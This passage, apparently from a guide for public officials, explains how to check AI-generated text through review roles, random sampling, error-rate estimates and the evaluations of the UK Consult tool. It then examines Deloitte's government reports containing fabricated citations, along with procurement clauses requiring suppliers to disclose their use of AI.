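The remaining 24% is about 8 of the 35 fields in an average application. If each takes a minute to check, 80,000 applications need about 11,200 hours, or seven full-time officials for a year, compared with 29 officials to check every field. But a manager who cut the team by three quarters would soon have a backlog, because measured productivity rose by only about 20%. With that gain, about eight people could do the work of ten.

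The gap has several causes. Officials have other work on each application, and the fields left to them are probably the difficult ones. The tool could not process about 10% of the documents because of their format. It also does not let officials skip whole applications. If the 24% were spread evenly, only about one application in 15,000 would have no field to check. The difficult fields probably cluster in practice, but most applications would still need a person to check them.

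An error the tool misses matters more than a false alarm. When the tool misses an error, the screen shows "No Verification Needed", so probably nobody checks, and the state may pay a false claim. A false alarm only takes up a minute while an official confirms that the invoice is fine. Marques and colleagues report that misses were rare (they call them "false positives", the reverse of the usual term). But 80,000 applications contain about 2.8 million fields, so missing an error in one field in a thousand would mean 2,800 misses. An official could clear the same number of false alarms in about 47 hours.

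False alarms still do some harm. Some officials lost confidence in the tool after minor errors and false alerts, and alerts don't help if people ignore them. The researchers prioritized keeping false alarms low when they chose the model. An office that uses software to decide which text can skip human review has more reason to prioritize avoiding missed errors.

After the tool was introduced, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which the researchers take as a sign that officials made fewer mistakes. That may be right, but the study had no comparison group. A tool that let more false claims through would also reduce appeals, because applicants rarely appeal when their claims are approved.

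The same team built a tool that summarises companies' applications for export funding. Before officials had the tool, their summaries shared few phrases with the model's. In a sample of 11 applications reviewed with it, the officials' summaries were almost identical to the model's. The researchers see this as better alignment, but the summaries would also match if officials had accepted the model's text without checking it.

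### A rule for combining software and people

Software can take over some comparisons completely, but its approval should not replace a person's check on anything that could change a decision.

| Result | What the office does |
|---|---|
| An exact comparison succeeds: a sum is right, a quotation matches word for word, or a DOI leads to the cited title | Nobody repeats that comparison |
| Any check fails, or the tool could not run it | A person opens the source before anyone changes the text |
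| A model marks a statement as supported, and an error in it could not change a decision | Nobody looks, apart from occasional test samples |
| A model marks a statement as supported, and the decision depends on it | A person verifies it anyway |
| Two models disagree about a statement | A person looks at it first |
| The tools report no omissions | A person still goes through the source for omissions |

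Some evidence supports the fifth row. Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 statements that their tool had accepted, without showing her the models' verdicts. She found errors in 3 of the 11 statements that a stronger model had disputed and in 2 of the other 89.

To measure a tool's catch rate on its own documents, an office can take the following steps:

1. Take documents that people have already checked thoroughly, together with their sources.
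2. Make copies and plant realistic errors in them, including omissions, as when testing human reviewers.
3. Run the tool on both versions with the settings staff will use. The altered copies give the catch rate for each type of error, and the clean ones give the false alarms.
4. Once the tool is in use, have an expert check a random sample of the statements it accepted, without knowing its verdicts.
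5. Repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the office changes the instructions.

The fourth step gives a second estimate that does not depend on how realistic the planted errors are:

catch rate = real errors flagged ÷ (real errors flagged + estimated errors accepted)

Masimov and colleagues estimated from the doctor's review that 3.2% of the 14,274 statements the tool had accepted were wrong, or about 452 statements. The tool had correctly flagged 284 other errors, so it caught about 39% of all errors (284 of about 736). Because the doctor reviewed only 100 statements, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

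## Dividing the review among several people and sampling large batches

Even with good software, people have to check whatever a decision depends on. A long report usually needs several reviewers, because a colleague who can judge the medical evidence may know nothing about appeal deadlines. No team can read 5,000 summaries in full, so the office has to judge the whole batch from a sample.

### Who checks what

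A ministry that uses generative AI to draft a report supporting new benefit rules could divide the review like this:

| Role | Checks | May take on trust | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Every statement, before handing over the draft and its sources | Nothing the model wrote | The source and page for each statement |
| Source checker, who did not write the draft | Every citation, quotation and figure against its source, then the sources for omissions | That the drafter chose suitable sources | "Supported", "changed" or "not found" for each statement |
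| Subject expert | Whether important evidence is missing and whether the conclusions follow | Figures and quotations marked "supported" | Her objections and which parts she read |
| Lawyer, if the document affects people's rights | Whether the reasons meet the legal test, and whether each law and ruling exists, supports the draft and is still in force | Facts marked "supported" | The legal basis and the version of each law |
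| Official who signs | Whether the other records are complete and refer to the final version, plus a few statements of her own choosing | The rest, if those few are right | Her name, the date, the version and any doubt she accepted |

The drafter supplies the sources because only she knows what she gave the model. If she has no source for a statement, she deletes it before anyone else spends time on it. Someone else has to check the sources, because the drafter knows what she meant and may not notice that the wording means something different. In a small office, one person can be both the expert and the official who signs, but nobody should be the only person to check her own draft.

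The expert can skip the figures only if she has a list of those the source checker compared and the source used for each. Without that list, she has to check the figures herself or assume that nobody did.

British government analysts already work in separate roles under *The AQuA Book* (2025), the official guidance on assuring analysis. According to its *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, analysts check their own work, an assurer reviews those checks and adds any others needed, and one person is accountable for each role even if a committee fills it. Under *Delivery, communication and sign-off*, the assurer must also confirm to the approver that the team has verified and documented the work and dealt properly with uncertainty.

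Staff under pressure tend to skip assurance logs. *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance on keeping these logs, points out that a full log also helps analysts resist unrealistic demands. A drafter whose manager wants the report by four o'clock can use the log to show that 40 statements are still unchecked.

A shared review also takes several people's time. In its *NYC Use Guidance*, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation tells city agencies to consider whether they have enough staff and expertise to check AI output, both now and in the long run.

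### Settling disagreements

In an invented example, the draft contains the claim that "most claimants" had trouble with an online form. The source checker finds that the survey figure is 46% and marks the statement "changed". The expert objects that the figure is 58% for claimants over 60. Both open the table, and the drafter puts both figures in the text.

Most factual disagreements should end once both reviewers look at the same page of the source. If the source is ambiguous, the draft can quote it so that readers see the ambiguity. Subject experts decide questions of judgement in their field, and the lawyer decides legal ones. The official who signs the document decides whether to issue it with a doubt unresolved. The record should name anyone who still disagrees and give their reasons, because later evidence may prove them right.

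Majority votes suit judgements that no source can settle, such as which theme a vague complaint belongs to. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests software that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. For eight of the test questions, three people labelled each response, and a theme counted if at least two of them had chosen it. Majority votes are unsuitable for checking facts, because two people who have not opened the source could overrule one who has.

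### Errors that staff find later

Staff who later use a document can find errors that the reviewers could not. For example, a call handler who explains the new benefit rules will soon learn if a form number is wrong. She needs a single address for reporting the error, and a form that asks only for the document, the passage and what she thinks is right. A named official should reply to her, tell colleagues to stop using the passage if the error is material, and check other documents for the same error.

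Woods requires Oregon's state employees to report "any anomalies or suspected data breaches" promptly. An employee could easily read this as a security rule and not think to report a wrong date in a summary. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that the output is good, as with the Home Office's asylum summaries.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get through, as with a single reviewer.

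Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a report contains 100 errors, and 20 of them concern a source that neither reviewer can open. Each reviewer catches 70 of the other 80. Together they miss one or two of those 80 and all 20 that concern the source, so about 21 errors remain. A third reviewer without access to the source would find about one more.

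In Song's experiment with language models as reviewers, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64 ÷ 150), but the actual overlap was 35.

An office can use the overlap to estimate how many errors a document contained. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then:

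estimated total = a × b ÷ m

If two reviewers find 12 and 10 errors, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is left. The formula assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, so the estimate is too low if they tend to miss the same ones. For Song's two models it gives 102 errors instead of 150, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

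### How to make reviewers miss different errors

It helps if reviewers check the output against separate sources. Two reviewers who compare a summary with the same transcript will both miss an error in the transcript, so one of them should listen to the recording. The sources must also be independent of each other, unlike the summary and the case note in Mrs Berg's file.

The office can also give reviewers separate tasks, such as splitting the two-way check on a summary between them. But if their tasks do not overlap, only one person looks for each error, so both reviewers should check the few statements on which the decision depends.

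In a blind first reading, the second reviewer gets a copy without her colleague's comments, and the two compare notes only afterwards. Otherwise she is likely to concentrate on the passages he marked and skim the rest.

The Department for Transport's evaluation provides a little evidence on blind reading, in which reviewers cannot see each other's answers. Two researchers separately sorted 50 responses to one question, and their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For two other questions, each researcher sorted all the responses to one and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work, and agreement was 0.99. The department does not say whether this figure is also a kappa. If it is the simple share of matching labels, the comparable figure from the blind exercise is 0.97. On either measure, the researchers disagreed less when they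 could see each other's answers. This may be because the second reader found the work sound, or because the second reader simply went along with it.

Having several people sign off can make a review worse, because each person sees the other names and checks less carefully. If two reviewers would each catch 70% of errors alone but only 40% each when they share the review, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, even if their misses are independent. Either one working alone would have missed only 30%. Something similar may have happened with the wrong footnotes in ENISA's report.

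A signature is more useful if it refers to a specific act, such as "I opened the sources for statements 1 to 40". A reviewer who has not opened them would have to sign a false statement, which most officials will not do.

### Oregon's rule for large batches

When a tool produces a batch of output, Woods requires that "an appropriate expert must apply domain knowledge and statistical sampling techniques" to vet it. The rule is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't specify a sample size or what to do if the sample contains errors. It is also hard to reconcile with another Oregon rule, that nobody may use an output without human review, because most of a sampled batch goes out unread. The two rules are compatible only if reviewing the sample counts as reviewing the batch, which is reasonable only if the sample is large enough and the office acts on the result.

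The sample also has to be random, because the first 50 files may all come from the same week or interviewer. Someone numbers all the items and lets software choose. Errors often cluster within a summary, for instance when a recording is poor, so the office should draw whole summaries from the batch. Checking 50 statements from five summaries would reveal much less than checking one statement from each of 50 summaries.

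South Africa's AI policy had 6 false references among 67. A reviewer who checked ten of the references at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false one. The chance that the first is genuine is 61/67, the chance that the second is also genuine is 60/66, and multiplying all ten such fractions gives a 36% chance that every reference in the sample is genuine.

| References checked | Chance of finding at least one false reference | Average number found |
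|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 89% | 1.8 |
| 26 | 95% | 2.3 |

Even with 26 checks, she would find all six only about once in 400 attempts. Sampling can reveal that a list has a problem, but someone still has to check the rest to correct the list. Checking all 67 references at two minutes each takes a little over two hours, so there is rarely a good reason to sample a single reference list.

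### What a clean sample proves

If a random sample of *n* items from a large batch contains no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the batch's error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 60 gives a limit of 5%, and a clean sample of 300 gives 1%.

The rule follows from the chance that a sample contains no errors. If a share *p* of the batch is wrong, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ for a sample of *n* items. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

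In a batch of 10,000 summaries, a 1% limit still allows up to 100 faulty ones. The rule holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the items she reads. If she catches only 70%, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises to 3 ÷ (0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%.

The rule is too pessimistic for short lists. If reviewers check 26 of 67 references and find none false, the rule allows for up to seven false references in the whole list, but the exact calculation rules out six or more at the same level of confidence.

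### Rare errors that do serious harm

If 5 of 5,000 interview summaries leave out a mention of suicide, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the office would have to check about 2,250 summaries.

A targeted check is much more efficient. The office searches all 5,000 transcripts for words such as "suicide" and "overdose", and a reviewer compares each matching transcript with its summary. Searching the summaries instead would miss the faulty ones, because they omit the word. Refusals, interviews with an interpreter and very long case files are also worth checking separately.

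Random checks are still necessary, because targeted ones find only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. The office should count the two sets of results separately. Targeted checks concentrate on the most worrying cases, so including them would distort the estimated error rate for the batch.

The same problem arises when officials read a sample of consultation responses to find out what people said. The Department for Transport built a calculator to work out how many they should read. With 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each present in at least 5% of responses, an official should read 120 at random to be 95% confident of seeing every theme. This would take over three hours at the average pace users reported. But a point made by only 25 of the 5,000 people would be missing from more than half of such samples. The department's tool therefore lists rare but important points separately,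 as "golden insights", for officials to review.

### When a sample fails

Before it draws the sample, the office should decide how many errors it will accept, because it is easy to excuse errors when a deadline is approaching. The limit should be zero for errors that could do serious harm.

When a sample fails, correcting only the errors found in it leaves most of the errors in a large batch uncorrected. If 2 of 100 summaries are wrong, the error rate in a batch of 5,000 could be between about 0.2% and 7%, or 12 to 350 faulty summaries. Drawing another sample in the hope of a better result doesn't help either. If 3% of a large batch is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no errors, and an office that draws up to three samples has a 79% chance of getting one without errors.

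When reviewers find errors in a sample, it is better to look for the cause. If the tool cuts off transcripts after 40 pages, for example, reviewers can check every summary of a longer transcript, and the office can draw a new random sample from the rest. If nobody can find the cause, or if a serious error could be anywhere, reviewers have to check everything or the office has to discard the batch and work from the sources. One fabricated reference is enough reason to check the whole reference list.

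Illingworth describes a set of asylum summaries in which 45 out of 203 failed, a rate that would exceed any reasonable limit. If those 203 were a random sample, between about 17% and 28% of all the summaries were probably unfit for use. At that rate, someone should compare every summary with its transcript before an official relies on it.

### How reviewers tested Consult

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government technology team, built a tool called Consult to sort them:

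1. The tool goes through all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. The officials running the consultation edit and approve the list.
3. A language model assigns one or more themes to each response.
4. Officials see how often each theme occurs and can open the responses behind it.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the third step on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits. The 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. They saw each response with the tool's themes already ticked and changed any ticks they disagreed with. Two people independently reviewed each of the first 17,000 responses, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738.

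The evaluation measures agreement with a score called F1, calculated for each response and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (themes one chose + themes the other chose)

If the tool selects themes A and B and the reviewer selects A, B and C, the F1 score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8.

Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, with an average F1 score of 0.816. Two reviewers of the same response chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult sorts responses at least as well as people do. After the consultation closed, a reviewer checked another 200 responses per question in case late responses differed from early ones. The F1 score for this check was 0.849.

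*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from an earlier test on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, where reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged and F1 was 0.76. The Scottish reviewers would have preferred to check only some responses but did not trust the tool enough. In the larger test, the median check took 19 seconds. At that pace, checking 70,738 responses would take about 370 hours.

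### What the agreement figures do not cover

Reviewers who start from the tool's answers may accept ones they would not have chosen themselves, a form of automation bias. In the Department for Transport's tests of its own tool, F1 was 0.75 when people had sorted the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when researchers amended the tool's answers. The gap is large, but it does not measure the bias exactly because the two tests used different responses.

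| Comparison | Did people see the tool's themes first? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, Scottish Government | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult and a reviewer, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.71 |
| Department for Transport's tool and researchers | Yes | 0.93 |
| Department for Transport's tool and people | No | 0.75 |

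The design also makes it easy for Consult to agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other. If each reviewer changes a random 20% of the tool's answers, each agrees with the tool 80% of the time, but they agree with each other only about 64% of the time. Consult would still score higher even if it had made many errors that neither reviewer noticed. The result does show that reviewers seldom made the same corrections, as one would expect if most of their changes were matters of taste.

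Officials also revised the themes between the two phases, so the scores of 0.816 and 0.710 are based on different lists of themes. This may matter a great deal, because F1 between Consult and the reviewers for responses submitted through a campaign website rose from between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase to about 0.86 in the second.

The figures give only indirect evidence of whether the list of themes was complete. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses (about 3,200) as making a point not on the list. In Scotland, where the tool could also assign "Other", it did so 47 times and reviewers did so 793 times. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult rarely detects a missing theme, so officials have to get the list right before the sorting starts. In the Department for Transport's blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified.

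Policy officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, so both Consult evaluations stress that the ranking of themes hardly changed. But in the one Scottish question for which the evaluation gives full counts, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B. The larger evaluation left themes found in fewer than 5% of responses out of its ranking comparison, so it does not show how well Consult handles rare points. It found no difference in accuracy between disabled and non-disabled respondents, but did not test other groups.

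The Department for Transport makes it optional to check how responses were sorted into themes, and its reviewers spend their time on the list of themes instead. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so an exact percentage is a poor measure of opinion among the wider public, and the department encourages phrases such as "a dominant view was". This is a good argument for consultations, but it would not justify optional checks for case files, where each summary concerns a particular person.

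The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult for answers to its questionnaire, while policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups (Independent Water Commission, 2025). According to Horton (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours reviewing the output. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have read them all. If a member of the public raised an important point in one of the thousands of campaign responses, whether it was picked up depended mainly on the tool.

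The Incubator for AI plans to make Consult more widely available in 2027, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Before then, it could have two people separately sort the same random sample of responses without seeing the tool's themes, then compare their results with each other and with the tool's.

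## Checking reports written by contractors

An official who drafts a report in-house can hand her sources to the next reviewer, but a consulting firm usually delivers only the finished text. The public body that paid for the report does not know which parts a model wrote or what the firm's own reviewers checked, though it is still responsible for any decision it bases on the report.

### The Australian welfare review

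In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software under which jobseekers can lose benefits for missing appointments or not meeting other obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law, and the department agreed to let the firm use a language model for this.

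Deloitte later described a second use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team had used ChatGPT and its own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format the footnotes. The department had not agreed to either.

On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the draft, including three links that led to error pages. Under the schedule, the department had until the end of 2 July to comment. Deloitte dated the final report 4 July, and the department published it that month.

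Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a reference to a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes him as saying that it was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret".

Rudge alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist asked the department about four of the report's sources. Deloitte assured the department that evening that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist sent further errors, including an invented quotation from a judge, which appeared in the main text. A deputy secretary then demanded a full check of all references and citations, and a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the corrected report before delivering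 it.

According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained on 8 September that Deloitte had told the Department of Finance about the role of AI in the errors but not her own department. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte agreed, and on 26 September it delivered a corrected report, which the department published a week later.

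The corrected report was the first version to disclose the use of a language model. However, as HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out, it mentioned only the tool that the department had approved for analysing code, not the other tools used on the footnotes.

Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all, and that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Its Australian chief executive apologised for this in October. A buyer who receives only an assurance that staff reviewed the output cannot know whether they reviewed it properly.

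### The checks that would have caught the errors

| In the report | What was wrong | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Six footnotes to a 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford | She never wrote it | Search the publisher's catalogue |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | It does not exist | Open the contents page of the issue |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | Right journal and issue, wrong title | Open the contents page of the issue |
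| *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about the Robodebt programme, cited as [2021] FCA 1019 | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case | Enter the number in a case-law database |
| A quotation from "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato* | The judge is Justice Davies, and her orders contain neither the words nor those paragraphs | Open the orders |
| A 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | Apparently two people, a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes | Look up the speaker |
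| Sections 42UC to 42UO of a social security act | There are no such sections | Open the act |

Each of these checks takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of welfare law. They cover only the first steps of a full citation check.

The official who tested links in July could not have found the invented works this way, because their references had no links. The works cited with the three dead links turned out to be real.

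After the first complaints, officials checked the references one by one in a table, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has also released. The part on the main report has about 140 entries. Officials marked about a third of them for review, some for small errors such as a wrong year, and could not find about 20 of the works.

The officials' check also had weaknesses. Deloitte had cited a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman five times under the wrong number. The officials caught the error in three entries and marked the other two "Accurate". Their table also has no column for the claim each reference was cited to support, so a reference to a real work could pass even if the work did not support what Deloitte wrote.

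### Did the errors affect the findings?

Deloitte said the corrections changed none of its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. This is plausible for much of the review, which relied on computer code, interviews and internal documents. If Deloitte found a software fault by reading the code, that finding does not depend on an invented law article elsewhere in the report.

Rudge instead argued that if Deloitte had to replace the references for a claim, the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source", according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*.

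Deloitte's list of replacements, which it sent on 22 August, helps to test both positions. If Deloitte had used a real source and the AI tool had garbled the reference, the correction should lead back to that source. This seems to have happened with Carney's article, since the real one appeared in the same journal issue.

The other replacements fit Rudge's explanation better. The six footnotes to Crawford's nonexistent book gave six different page ranges. Deloitte replaced all six with the same chapter, which she had written with two others, and gave no page numbers. The report also cited a second book that she never wrote. Deloitte replaced it with a volume she had co-edited in 2020, while officials assumed the authors had meant her 2017 book. Adams's supposed article was about social security, but its replacement is about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office.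 Deloitte also added an article on regulation to support the same passage.

Even the corrected reference to Carney may not support the text. Deloitte had cited him for a recommendation to build the software from flexible modules, but the journalist objected that Carney argues against excessive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and argued that modules would help caseworkers treat people individually, but that argument does not show that Carney recommended them.

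Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its team had given the AI tool a complete source list along with the draft footnotes. Deloitte could have settled much of this dispute by publishing that list, because it would have shown which sources the authors had before the tool changed anything.

An AI analysis can be correct, and the department had approved AI for the code analysis. An academic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) therefore went too far in saying that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". Whether the analysis was correct depends on how Deloitte tested the output. The firm's chief risk officer directed the review that reaffirmed the findings, so a retest of some of the code by an outside specialist would be better evidence.

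The findings about the software may well be sound, but the legal and policy claims whose sources Deloitte replaced should count as unsupported until someone traces each one to a page in a source. Neither Deloitte's general assurance nor the department's table does this.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan for its health workforce, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that at least four of the papers cited in the plan did not exist or could not be found.

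Deloitte cited two of the four papers for claims about money. It cited one for the claim that incentives to keep staff cost less than recruiting and training new staff. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said that her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for it. Deloitte cited the other for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, whom Deloitte named as an author, said that the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

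Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report and that staff had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations", as Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. This is a weak defence, even if it is accurate. When someone adds a reference to support a finished sentence, the author did not draw the claim from that source. Even a few such references can matter a great deal if they concern the cost of the options a government is choosing between.

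The province argues more convincingly that the report's long-term value lies in a model for forecasting staff needs, and that the false citations did not affect it, according to Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. As in Australia, this may be true of the model, but the claims about cost still lack support. An official who wants to use the plan to justify retention bonuses first needs to find real evidence for them.

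Both governments asked Deloitte to check its own work after journalists found the errors. The Canadian case also shows that a buyer cannot count on a professional regulator. The province's accounting body took up a complaint but dropped it in May 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company the body does not regulate, rather than with the accounting firm Deloitte LLP.

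### What a buyer should require

Suppliers should disclose their use of AI for each task and update that disclosure when they deliver each draft. The Australian department knew about the use of AI for code analysis, but the errors came from footnote work that Deloitte regarded as formatting. A question in the tender documents would probably have missed this, because the team used those tools only at the end.

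The buyer also needs a source file that lists, for every factual claim, the source, the page and a copy or working link. With this file, the buyer can catch references invented by a person or by AI, even if the supplier conceals its use of AI. Compiling the file at the end of a project is a lot of work, but authors who note their sources as they write already have most of it.

The right to inspect working papers matters when a report's claims rest on unpublished sources. Deloitte's footnotes cited interview records and documents "held on file", and officials marked these as accurate while noting that they were not publicly available. A buyer should ask to see a few such records and read them. If the supplier promised interviewees confidentiality, it can remove their names or show the notes only on its own premises.

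Before accepting the report, the buyer checks a random sample of references, sized to suit the length of the list. In the Australian report, where about 20 of 140 entries could not be traced to a source, ten random checks would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one such entry, and twenty about 96%. Twenty checks take 40 minutes at two minutes each.

A random sample can easily miss a few false references in a long list, so the buyer should also trace every claim that a major recommendation depends on. In the Canadian plan, this would have included both claims about cost.

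Finally, the contract should tie a substantial payment to this check. The Australian department could ask for its money back because the last instalment depended on a final report of professional quality. Withholding a payment is easier than recovering one, though, because a buyer who has paid in full has to negotiate or sue.

A contract could combine these requirements in wording like this, which a lawyer would need to adapt:

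> With each draft, the supplier lists every task for which it or a subcontractor used generative AI, including summarising, editing and formatting, and names the tool. It also delivers a file giving the source and page for each factual claim. The buyer may inspect interview notes, calculations and the prompts and outputs of AI tools. The buyer has 15 working days to check the final draft, and the last 25% of the fee is due only when the draft passes. If a cited source does not exist, the supplier pays for someone outside the project team to recheck every claim, and the 15 days start again.

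The fixed period matters as much as the money. Nobody at the Australian department could have read the report and properly checked its 140 references between midday on 1 July and the end of the next day.

Banning suppliers from using AI would be simpler, but a ban is hard to enforce because the buyer sees only the finished text. It would also rule out uses that work well. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns buyers that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

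### What governments have put into contracts

Australia already had model clauses on AI when Deloitte delivered its report. *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's own lawyers, dates them to 17 March 2025, three months after the department hired Deloitte. The clauses cover suppliers that use AI to provide a service as well as those that build AI systems. The law firm Mallesons notes in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that they are optional and that suppliers may not be able to show an auditor that they have complied. The Digital Transformation Agency's contract template includes an optional clause on auditing the supplier's AI records.

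Australia has since changed the forms for its panels of approved consultants, including the panel through which the department had hired Deloitte. Buyers must now state whether they consent to the use of AI. If they do, the supplier must explain which systems it will use, how and to what extent. According to a Department of Finance email summarising the new terms, the supplier may use only systems the buyer has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of their use.

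These terms would have required Deloitte to get approval for the tools it used on the footnotes. The duty to check quality would have added less, since Deloitte's own policy already required staff to review all AI output against the sources. The records are more promising, but only if the buyer asks to see them. The email mentions neither a source file nor a check by the buyer before acceptance, but the user guide recommends milestone payments, which a buyer could make conditional on such a check.

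Standard contracts outside the panels have taken longer. In May 2026 the Department of Finance was still adding clauses on AI to them, according to its *APS AI Plan* (2026). Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that one planned clause would make contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI. The clause would stop a supplier from blaming its software for errors, but it would not help the buyer find them.

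Newfoundland and Labrador has changed its policy on disclosing AI use in public procurement, according to Ricochet. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* gives buyers guidance on suppliers' AI. In one of its examples, a video conferencing supplier offers automatic transcripts, and the buyer should consider how the meeting records will be used. Buyers of research reports have to ask about accuracy as well as data use.

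In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would require contractors to disclose all AI systems they use to perform a contract. JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that the clause may not cover a consultant who only uses AI to write a report, because the draft tells officials to insert it in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The GSA postponed the clause later that month and extended the comment period, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

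### Whether anyone has enforced the terms

No government appears to have publicly penalised a supplier under its new AI terms. The Australian refund came earlier and relied on the ordinary expectation that a final report meets professional standards. The premier of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, said he would discuss with his staff whether to ask for money back (Medicine Hat News, 2025), but there is no public sign of a refund.

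Australia could go further than a refund. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December 2025 officials told senators the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers and asking other departments about the firm's work. The department had previously suspended the research firm McNair yellowSquares from the same list for just over a year, until September 2025, after incidents that an outside investigator attributed to an employee who had broken company policy. McNair had to improve its training and data checks before it could return.

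Official figures on supplier misconduct would not reveal a case like Deloitte's. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) notes that three reports to the Senate on large consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the government's supplier code of conduct. Those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, more than four times the value of the welfare review.

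## Recording the use of AI and correcting published errors

When an official document contains a false statement, somebody will ask how it got there. West Midlands Police, in England, gave Parliament two wrong explanations before giving the right one, which was that an officer had used generative AI without authorisation. The force's chief had not known about it.

### The match that never took place

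The false statement concerned Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests and disorder. On 16 October a safety advisory group, through which the police and others advise the city council on events, decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

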